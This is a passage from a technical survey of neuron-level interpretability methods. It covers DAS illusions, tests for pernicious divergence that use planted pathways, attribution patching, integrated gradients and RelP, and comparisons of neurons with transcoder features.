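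Real MLP blocks can easily contain such directions. The output weights of a GPT-2 small block turn 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. An optimiser can combine a direction in those dimensions that tracks the concept with a dormant direction that affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task with distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent. They looked for a direction that makes the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They ran one search over the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another over the residual stream after that layer. The figures are the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed at the last token. A figure above 100% means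 that the average patch makes the model prefer the wrong name.

| Patch | Layer 8 MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, they counted any part that the name mover heads don't read as disconnected. The residual-stream direction passes both comparisons, while most of the MLP direction's effect disappears. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding one in the MLP is poor evidence about what the layer learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because everything earlier components write at that position has to pass through it.

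### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions will be common but reject the word "illusion". They see the directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it can reject a genuine mechanism. In the tiny network, for example, the direction for h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along the remaining direction raises the output to only 1.8 instead of 5.

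This result depends on scaling, because the remaining direction is shorter than 1 and the patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. The rescaled patch gives hidden units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so nothing is lost, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The misleading direction also passes the test, because in a network with one output the remaining part always points the same way. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in a real model.

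Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Measuring the share of the logit difference removed can also exaggerate small changes. With two possible answers, lowering the probability of the right one from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components often share a signal, so one that consistently removes half of the difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

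A second experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues suspect that those directions would not work for other facts.

The two groups disagree less on the practical question, and neither concludes that the layer 8 MLP carries much information about the names' positions. When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object search, the best direction in the residual stream changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases, while the best direction in the MLP did so in 4%.

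### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call an internal state divergent if it lies outside the distribution of states that real inputs produce. They found divergence with three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. Divergence alone doesn't make a result wrong. For example, if a patch changes MLP activations only in ways that the output weights map to zero, it doesn't affect the rest of the model.

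Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", when it changes the explanation of how the model reached its answer. In another of their examples, a layer feeds three ReLU units, and the model chooses class A if the units' sum is positive. The third unit computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The third unit is zero on all four real inputs, two from class A and two from class B. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the third unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two at zero. The model now chooses A, as expected, but entirely because of a unit that no real class A input activates.

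Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. The experiment shows that adding the vector makes the model choose A, but not how the model recognises class A on its own. Grant and colleagues also warn that an intervention may look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. They have no general method for distinguishing harmful from harmless divergence.

### Planting a wrong route

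A researcher normally can't tell which route a real model took, so there is nothing to check a detection method against. In a preprint, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get around this by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each added unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the normalised input of a later MLP, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u · x on any test prompt. If that value never exceeds 3.0 and b is 3.2, the unit is always zero on the test prompts. A patch that raises u · x to 4.0 gives it an activation of 0.8, which can then push the model towards an answer.

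Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, on subject-verb agreement prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet" and on a task where the model chooses "he" or "she". They then switched off the planted pathways. Any intervention that stopped producing the expected answer had succeeded by the wrong route, relying on those pathways.

#### Distance from normal activations

One way to detect these cases is to measure how far the patched activations are from normal ones. The library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) does this for reward models, which score the quality of a text. It uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. But a patch that works by the natural route can also have a large effect.

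Liu and Chen's results suggest that distance is a poor guide. The table shows the range of AUC scores across models and tasks for successful interventions only, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | Pathway visible in single neurons | Pathway hidden within normal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest normal activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
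| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the "he" or "she" task, interventions that gave the right answer by the wrong route kept activations closer to normal than genuine successes did in every model. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can decide the answer through a planted pathway, while the natural route often needs a larger one.

#### The clamping test

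Their alternative looks at later neurons instead of the patched activations. They record each neuron's range on real prompts that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run while clamping every later MLP neuron at the final position to its range. The score is

(LD_patched − LD_clamped) / typical LD

where LD is the logit difference in favour of the answer that the patched model gave, and the typical LD is the median size on real prompts. Negative scores count as zero. For example, suppose a patch gives "are" a logit difference of 2.0 and drives a later neuron to 9, although it normally stays below 4 when the answer is "are". Clamping it to 4 lowers the logit difference to −0.5. If the typical value is 1.5, the score is 2.5 / 1.5, or about 1.7, so the answer depended on abnormal activity.

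The test worked well when the pathway pushed single neurons outside their ranges. The setup guaranteed part of this success, because clamping a newly added unit to its normal value of zero almost switches the pathway off. The harder case spread the signal over 128 existing neurons and kept each one within its range, so only the combination was abnormal. In this case, clamping scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. In GPT-2, it scored 0.94 on agreement but only 0.54 on the other task.

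Projecting the activations onto nearby normal ones beforehand helped in several cases, but the score was still 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen on "he" or "she". Individual scores are also unstable. Running one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor changed some of them by up to 0.21.

#### Models with nothing planted

In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions scored above 1 on the clamping test, with the maximum coming from DAS. No successful full patch, which replaced the entire residual stream at one position, scored above 1 in any of the four models.

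Liu and Chen got some suspicious results from Qwen when they barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the main direction of variation in the activations. Of the 154 successes, 49 scored above 1 on agreement. Liu and Chen call these candidates because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model.

The low rates are reassuring only about wrong-route successes that are visible in single neurons. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of these, but at most 2.6% of those hidden within normal ranges.

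### Optimised directions and plain patches

There is strong evidence against trusting an optimised direction on its own. DAS searches for a direction that produces the answer by any route. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. It used the natural route more often when that route's signal was strong. On the agreement task, the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen.

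Penalizing abnormal activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that used planted pathways from nearly 100% to under 5% in GPT-2 on the "he" or "she" task. But when the genuine directions were excluded, nearly all of the remaining successes still used planted pathways.

Patching a whole component involves no such search, and it changes any cancelling parts together, so it can't create an effect by separating them. In the layer 8 MLP, the learned direction seemed to matter, but the full patch correctly suggested that the layer contributed little. Liu and Chen's full patches are also reassuring, but they replaced the residual stream, not the output of one head or MLP.

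Patching a single neuron is probably much less likely to give the right answer by an unnatural route than patching a learned direction, but Liu and Chen didn't test single neurons. The architecture fixes the neuron's direction, and its new activation comes from a real prompt, so it stays within its normal range. A single neuron also usually changes the residual stream only a little. Some risk remains because the patch can change the neuron without changing others that normally cancel its effect, and the resulting combination may be abnormal even though every value is normal. Choosing the highest-scoring neuron out of 36,864 is also a mild form of optimisation.

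Scaling a neuron beyond its recorded range is riskier than patching it from a matched prompt. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied features by up to 15.

### Checks and their blind spots

For a single neuron, the quickest check is to patch its whole MLP block at the same position. If the neuron has a clear effect but the block has none, the researcher should look for neurons that cancel its effect and patch them together with it. The block's lack of effect can't show that the neuron is unimportant, because the cancellation may be part of how the model works.

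Removing the disconnected part of a direction is useful for a learned direction but not for a neuron. In GPT-2 small, at least three-quarters of the average neuron's direction, measured by squared length, is disconnected. Removing that part leaves a mixture of many neurons, so patching the remainder no longer tests the original neuron.

The clamping test needs one extra run per patch once the normal ranges are known. A researcher would record separate ranges for prompts that lead to "are" and to "is" in the running example, preferably on prompts not used for patching. Liu and Chen's version misses abnormal combinations, as well as pathways through attention heads or at other positions. Self-repair can also distort the score, because later components may respond to the clamping.

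Varying the nouns and sentence structures helps here too, though nobody can test every context. A researcher can also plant a pathway in a copy of the model to see whether the chosen check detects it. Detecting it shows only that the check can find pathways like the planted one. In Liu and Chen's main GPT-2 experiments, each configuration of 1,500 interventions took two to eight minutes on a consumer graphics card or a laptop.

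## Ranking every neuron with gradients

Activation patching requires one run of the model for each neuron at each position. Patching all 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small at six positions takes 221,184 runs for one pair of prompts, or about 66 million for 300 pairs. Gradient methods estimate the effects of all these patches from a few passes through the model. The estimates can be badly wrong, so they are best used to choose which neurons to patch.

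### Attribution patching

Attribution patching assumes that the logit difference changes in a straight line as a neuron's activation changes. Let LD(a) be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt when we set one neuron's activation to a. A first-order approximation gives

LD(a_clean) ≈ LD(a_corrupted) + (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂LD/∂a

where ∂LD/∂a is the gradient at the corrupted activation. The estimated effect of the patch is therefore

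estimate = (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂LD/∂a

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every neuron's activation.
2. Do the same for the corrupted prompt.
3. Run a backward pass from the corrupted run's logit difference. Training uses the same calculation, but here we keep the gradients for the activations instead of the weights.
4. For each neuron and position, multiply the difference in activation by the gradient.

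One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron at every position, because it applies the chain rule backward from the output and reuses each intermediate result. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward run, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward runs.

The estimate is accurate for the late neuron from the earlier examples, whose activation is 4 on the plural prompt and 1 on the singular one. The gradient is 0.075, so the estimate is 3 × 0.075 = 0.225, which matches the result of real patching. They match because only the final normalisation lies between this neuron and the output, and a single neuron barely changes that normalisation.

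Suppose an early neuron has the same two activations and feeds a later neuron that computes ReLU(a − 3). Each unit of the later neuron's activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference.

| Prompt | Early neuron | Later neuron | Contribution to the logit difference | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Real patching raises the logit difference by 0.5, but the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0 because the later neuron is off in the corrupted run, and a tiny increase in the early neuron's activation doesn't turn it on. A nonlinearity in such a flat region is called saturated. GELU is also nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, and so is softmax when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1.

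Taking the gradient on the clean prompt instead produces the opposite error. The gradient there is 0.5, so the estimated effect of inserting the corrupted activation is −1.5, three times the true effect of −0.5. Computing both estimates is useful because it takes little extra compute and a large gap between them is a warning sign, although the true effects of patching in the two directions can also differ.

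### Sources of error

*AtP* (2024) finds that attribution patching performs best among the fast approximations compared, but misses two kinds of important component. One kind is missed when an attention softmax is saturated. For this case, the paper proposes recomputing the softmax exactly when patching a head's queries or keys, and using the gradient only for the computation after the softmax.

Gradients can also underrate a neuron whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 0.30 and its true indirect effect is −0.15, but the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −0.29. The estimated total is then 0.01 instead of 0.15, and this error in one path drops the neuron to the bottom of the ranking. AtP\* breaks up the cancellation by dropping parts of the backward pass.

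A more general account comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They attribute most of the error to curvature, meaning that the gradient changes between the corrupted and clean activations. For a single neuron, their correction is

effect ≈ gδ + ½hδ²

where δ is the change in activation, g is the gradient and h is the second derivative. For example, suppose a neuron contributes 0.1a + 0.05a² to the logit difference and goes from 1 to 4. The true effect is 1.05. The gradient at 1 is 0.2, so attribution patching gives 0.6. The second derivative is 0.1, so the correction adds 0.45 and the result is exact.

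They also use the size of the correction relative to the original estimate, here 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75, as a reliability score. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the heads and neurons tested. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

The curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between this overall curvature and the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. The estimate can therefore still be wrong for a neuron read after its nonlinearity. For these neurons, the correction reduced the error by only 2% to 7%, compared with 56% to 67% for neurons read before the nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang interpret the small reduction as a sign that these neurons' effects were already close to linear.

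A ranking that is good overall can still miss an important component. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching placed 19 of the 20 most important attention heads in its top 20. The exception was head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names. It ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

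#### The role of LayerNorm

LayerNorm was an obvious possible source of error, because its gradient can be zero even when a patch has a large effect. For example, if the residual stream is (2, 0) and normalisation simply divides by its length, the result is (1, 0). A patch that changes the stream to (−2, 0) changes the result to (−1, 0). But the gradient-based estimate of this change is zero, because making the original vector slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the normalised one.

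Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation with their version of GPT-2 small that has no LayerNorm. On 480 IOI prompts, they patched the residual stream before each block and compared the true effects with the estimates. Removing LayerNorm did not notably improve the estimates. Compared with a fine-tuned copy that kept LayerNorm, the average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They conclude that other nonlinearities are probably responsible for the errors. The experiment doesn't cover patching single neurons, which usually changes the stream much less.

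### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses the average gradient along a path between the two activations, rather than the gradient at one end:

IG = (a_clean − a_corrupted) × (1/n) × (sum of ∂LD/∂a at n points along the path)

In the saturated example, the gradient is 0 when the early neuron's activation is between 1 and 3, and 0.5 when it is between 3 and 4. The average gradient is 0.5 / 3, and multiplying it by the activation's change of 3 gives 0.5, the true effect. With ten evenly spaced points (1.3, 1.6 and so on up to 4.0), four are above 3, so the estimate is 0.6. With 100 points, it is 0.51.

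If we move one neuron at a time and use enough points, the method gives the exact effect of activation patching. But for a single neuron, ten backward passes take more compute than one patched run. We save compute by moving many neurons together and reading all of their gradients from the same passes. The scores are then estimates again, because each gradient depends on the activations of the other neurons.

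The compute required can grow quickly. Zhang and Wang calculated integrated gradients separately for each attention head and estimated that ten steps would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion or more parameters.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers when calculating the gradient:

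RelP = (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂LD_frozen/∂a

The forward run is unchanged, so the activations and the logit difference are still the model's own. Only the backward pass follows different rules:

| Operation | Rule for the backward pass |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Hold the divisor fixed |
| GELU or SiLU, written as x × s(x) | Hold s(x) fixed |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights fixed |
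| Product of two vectors in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient |

The halving prevents double counting. Suppose a gated neuron multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6. The gradient with respect to the 3 is 2, so the 3 gets credit for 3 × 2 = 6. By the same calculation the 2 also gets credit for 6, which makes 12 in total. Halving both gives 3 + 3 = 6.

Freezing the normalisation makes predictions more accurate for some patches and less accurate for others. When the stream goes from (2, 0) to (−2, 0), RelP divides the change of −4 by the fixed length of 2 and correctly predicts a change of −2. When the stream goes from (2, 0) to (4, 0), the normalised stream doesn't change, but RelP predicts an increase of 1. RelP also doesn't solve the saturated ReLU example, because it would hold the inactive neuron's multiplier at zero.

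*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, compared with 0.956 for RelP's. RelP was also much better for the residual stream, but its gains for attention outputs were smaller. These gains don't contradict the LayerNorm result, because RelP also freezes the attention weights and activation functions.

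These tests cover whole blocks, so they don't show how accurate RelP is for a single neuron. RelP also requires a rule for every kind of operation in a model, whereas ordinary gradients work on any architecture without such rules.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues developed RelP at the same time and applied it to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four agreement tasks, with prompts ranging from short phrases such as "The parents" to phrases with a relative clause, such as "The athlete that the managers like". Each task had 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs.

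They scored each neuron at each position, averaged the scores over the training pairs and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then used mean ablation in the original model to measure the set's faithfulness and completeness on the held-out pairs. Repeating this for sets of different sizes showed how many neurons the behaviour needed.

With integrated gradients, sets of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP outputs, as mentioned earlier. With RelP, about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's total, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks. This count includes a neuron once for each position where it appears, so the number of distinct neurons may be even lower. RelP did better with one backward pass than integrated gradients did with ten.

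Arora and colleagues also looked at what the selected neurons respond to in prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the neurons were generally in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17, for instance, fires on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, the highest-scoring neurons were in the last few layers, including one that fires before forms of "be". This fits the running example, in which attention heads carry the subject's number to the last position. Some other neurons had descriptions with no obvious connection to grammar.

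When a behaviour has no natural prompt pair, the method can use zero in place of the corrupted activation, which makes the score the activation times the gradient. Arora and colleagues found that MLP activations still gave much smaller sets than MLP outputs, and that RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. However, neurons that are always active can now get high scores. In later experiments, Arora and colleagues manually removed 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many positions.

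RelP's advantage may not extend to larger components. On a benchmark of attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, RelP and a version of attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08. Random choices had an average error of 0.74.

An 8-billion-parameter model is also not small. Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement comparison on Gemma 2 2B and again found that sets of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP outputs. But Gemma 2 2B is still more than 15 times the size of GPT-2 small and, unlike GPT-2, has gated MLPs, so 200 neurons may not be enough in GPT-2 small.

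### State capitals

The second experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To answer "Austin", the model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Arora and colleagues used RelP without prompt pairs to score each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum.

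For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers hand-picked 23 whose machine-written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six clusters: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then scaled each cluster's activations and checked the model's top answer.

Scaling five of the clusters changed the answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling the "state" cluster, which had six neurons, did not change the top answer.

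The "state" result is a useful warning because those neurons had high scores and fitting descriptions. Other neurons might have compensated, or the logits might have changed without changing the top answer. The scoring method could also be responsible, since a neuron that raises all five top logits equally would score highly without affecting the choice between them. Scoring by a logit difference would have excluded such neurons.

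The strongest result concerns neuron 8,079 in layer 23, from the "say a capital" cluster. On most of the 50 questions, scaling this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence, from many questions rather than one chosen example, that the neuron affects the step from a state to its capital.

The evidence for the full six-part explanation is weaker. The 23 neurons are only 9% of those that RelP found, and choosing them by their descriptions made them more likely to fit a neat explanation. The experiment doesn't show what the other 234 neurons contribute. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

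### From ranking to shortlist

A gradient ranking can be wrong about any particular neuron, but real patching can correct many of its errors with little compute. Patching the 500 highest-ranked entries in GPT-2 small takes 500 runs for one prompt pair, about 0.2% of the full sweep. This removes neurons whose effects the gradient overestimated and replaces the other estimates with measured effects.

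Neurons that the gradient underrated are a harder problem because they never reach the shortlist. *AtP* proposes patching random subsets of the low-ranked remainder to bound statistically how large the missed effects could be. Testing neurons one by one would be inefficient because even if 300 random tests found nothing, a researcher could be about 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of the remaining 221,000 entries matter, and 1% is still about 2,200.

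Larger subsets are more likely to include a rare but important neuron. If the remainder contains 20 such neurons, a random tenth of it will include at least one about 88% of the time. But patching thousands of neurons together can hide effects that cancel, or add many tiny effects into a large total. When a subset has a large effect, the researcher can split it in half and patch each half to look for the cause.

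The researcher should also patch the shortlist on prompt pairs not used in the ranking. The highest score out of 221,184 is likely to be partly due to luck, especially if it comes from a single pair. Patching neurons individually doesn't show whether they work together, so the final set needs its own ablation test, as in the agreement experiment.

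## Neurons compared with learned features

Studying neurons directly avoids training a second network but may miss concepts that no single neuron represents. Until recently, most researchers considered that loss too large. Newer comparisons suggest that it is modest in late layers, partly because many features that transcoders learn there are close copies of neurons.

### The argument for learned features

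Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made an influential version of the argument in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found the resulting features much easier to interpret than the neurons. This fits the superposition account, since a dictionary with more features than neurons can give each concept its own unit.

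Later support for learned features over neurons came largely from automated interpretability scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite two 2025 studies by Paulo and colleagues, in which learned features scored higher than neurons, and transcoders scored higher than sparse autoencoders.

Ameisen and colleagues also argue that neurons offer a worse trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders. A graph with fewer active units is easier to read but approximates the model less accurately. When they kept only the neurons above an activation threshold, the neurons reproduced both the layers' outputs and the model's predictions less accurately than transcoders did at comparable sparsity. Arora and colleagues object that this tests only one way of using neurons. A more direct test would run the same gradient-based tracing method with neurons in place of transcoders, but Ameisen and colleagues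 don't report one.

### The argument for neurons

Neurons need no training, and they have no reconstruction error unless a researcher keeps only a few of them. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues kept the ten largest neuron activations at each token in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). These explained 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for a sparse autoencoder. Ten is a strict limit, since many public transcoders have around 50 features active at a time.

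Arora and colleagues compared neuron circuits with circuits of sparse autoencoder features on the agreement task. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger to be equally faithful. RelP eliminated this difference and produced the 200-neuron circuits described in the previous section. The comparison favored the autoencoders because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra node. It did not include transcoders, so it can't settle the dispute with Ameisen and colleagues.

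Ye and colleagues used SAEBench, a set of standard tests for learned features. The table gives some of their results for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an untrained network as a baseline.

| Units | Description score | Probe accuracy | Concept splitting (lower is better) | Separating correlated properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.041 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
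| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.170 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.104 |
| Untrained network | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

The description score measures how well a machine-written description predicts where a unit is active. Ye and colleagues conclude that the methods are broadly comparable, but the gaps look larger when scores are compared with an untrained network's. The neurons scored only 0.03 above this baseline, and the autoencoder 0.10. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons closed most of this gap but lowered probe accuracy below the untrained network's. Weak activations therefore seem to carry useful information even though they make neurons harder to describe.

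The untrained network scored almost zero on concept splitting, nearly matching the neurons' perfect score, so that score is limited evidence in the neurons' favor. A basis with no unit for a concept can't split it into several units. The autoencoder's clearest lead was in separating correlated properties, such as a person's gender and profession, but Ye and colleagues warn that this score is very unstable.

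One author also inspected 50 units of each kind without knowing which method had produced them, and found a clear pattern in 14 neurons, 15 autoencoder features and 27 transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's lead came from surface patterns such as a particular word. The counts of units that tracked a broader concept were similar, at 8, 9 and 11 respectively. With one annotator and so few units, the differences between these three counts could easily be due to chance.

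*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that common interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders in image models did not correlate with one another. A method's lead on a single score is therefore weak evidence that people would understand its features better.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski took a different approach to the dispute, checking how many features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models are effectively just neurons. Piotrowski also co-authored *circuit-tracer*, so this challenge to transcoders comes partly from someone who builds tools for them.

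A transcoder feature has an encoder, the direction in the MLP's input that activates it, and a decoder, the direction it adds to the output. A neuron has the same two parts. For a gated neuron, the encoder is w_up ± w_gate, depending on the sign of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature f a neuron feature if a single neuron n satisfies both

cos(encoder of f, encoder of n) > 0.7

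cos(decoder of f, decoder of n) > 0.7

The threshold is sometimes 0.6 instead. Both thresholds are far above chance. In Gemma 3 4B, where these vectors have 2,560 entries, the best match for a random direction among the layer's 20,480 neuron encoders would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also formed a visibly separate cluster, so the threshold doesn't divide a continuum.

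A neuron feature and its matched neuron are active on similar text. The neuron's activation predicted whether the feature was active with a median AUC of at least 0.977. But the feature was more selective, and was typically active about a third as often as the neuron was among the 32 strongest in its layer.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but a large share of the active features. The table covers the layer two-thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, with a threshold of 0.6. Each transcoder has 262,144 features. The second column divides by the number of neuron sides, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately.

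| Model | Neuron sides relative to transcoder width | Neuron features in the dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3% | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.8% | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.7% | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.4% | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the growing share of neuron features in the dictionary to the number of neurons, which increases with model size while the transcoder's width stays the same. This explanation fits the three smaller models fairly well. In the 27B model, the dictionary contains about 97,000 neuron features for 43,008 neuron sides, so many neurons must have several copies.

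The paper's main claim, that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers, holds for 7 of the 13 transcoders when the share is averaged over the second half of each model with a threshold of 0.7. The share ranged from 14% in Qwen3 1.7B to 59% in Gemma 3 4B.

In Gemma 3 4B, however, the share of activations starts near zero in the early layers and passes 50% only around the middle of the model. In circuit-tracing graphs, neuron features made up at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers, and usually less when only the most influential nodes were kept. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

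### Features that survive retraining

If a feature reflects something in the model, a transcoder retrained from a different random start should learn it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a feature with a similar encoder and decoder.

For transcoders that keep the 64 strongest features at each token, the results were:

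| Dictionary size | Stable features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 90% of neuron features were stable at every dictionary size shown, but only about 1% of the other features in the largest dictionary were stable. Making the dictionary 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features, so most of the extra features depended on the random start.

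But some features that match no neuron also recur. JumpReLU transcoders, which give each feature its own learned threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of features, had about 67,000 stable features at a width of 262,000 but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 features recurred without matching any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. They could be concepts that the model spreads over several neurons, as supporters of learned features would expect.

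The learned features also depend on the starting weights. In one transcoder that kept the 64 strongest features, the features that didn't match a neuron stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead, 92% still had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start. Training reached the same loss from both starts, but faster from the neuron directions. The exact directions of many features therefore seem partly arbitrary.

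A further test compared each transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. The Jacobian is a matrix, computed for each token, of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The transcoder's neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all its other features together reached only about 0.05. The test covers only very small input changes, so the other features might still predict the effects of larger interventions.

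### The sorting test

These results concern weights and responses and don't show whether a person can understand the units. To test that, Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test. A language model reads ten passages that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B, then decides which of the two units a new passage activates. Each comparison used 500 trials, and guessing would be right half the time.

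Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the example passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, but clearly worse when the passages came from the whole range. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations may therefore be as good as a label for a transcoder feature, but it is less likely to fit the neuron's weaker activations.

The test is also lenient toward both neurons and learned features, because a high score shows only that two units differ, and either one could still have several meanings. For example, a neuron that responds to both legal citations and household objects is easy to tell apart from a neuron for dates.

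A case from Gemma 3 4B shows what learned features can add. On a prompt that asks for the translation of the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent" and "visibility", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "Ted". A transcoder trained for the study had a feature whose strongest activations were all on "red". Its decoder was approximately

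0.68 n₁ + 0.38 n₂ + 0.15 n₃ + 0.09 n₄

where n₁ is the output direction of the "red" and "transparent" neuron, n₂ that of the colour neuron, and n₃ and n₄ those of two neurons that respond to similar spellings. This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for n₁ alone. Google DeepMind's public transcoder for the same layer found no such feature on this prompt. Its relevant features copied the neurons, including the one that mixes "red" with "transparent", so using a transcoder doesn't guarantee a cleaner unit.

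### Reconstruction and replacement

A sparse stand-in for an MLP can be accurate in two ways. Reconstruction measures how closely it reproduces the layer's output, usually with the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = (sum of |y − ŷ|²) / (sum of |y − ȳ|²)

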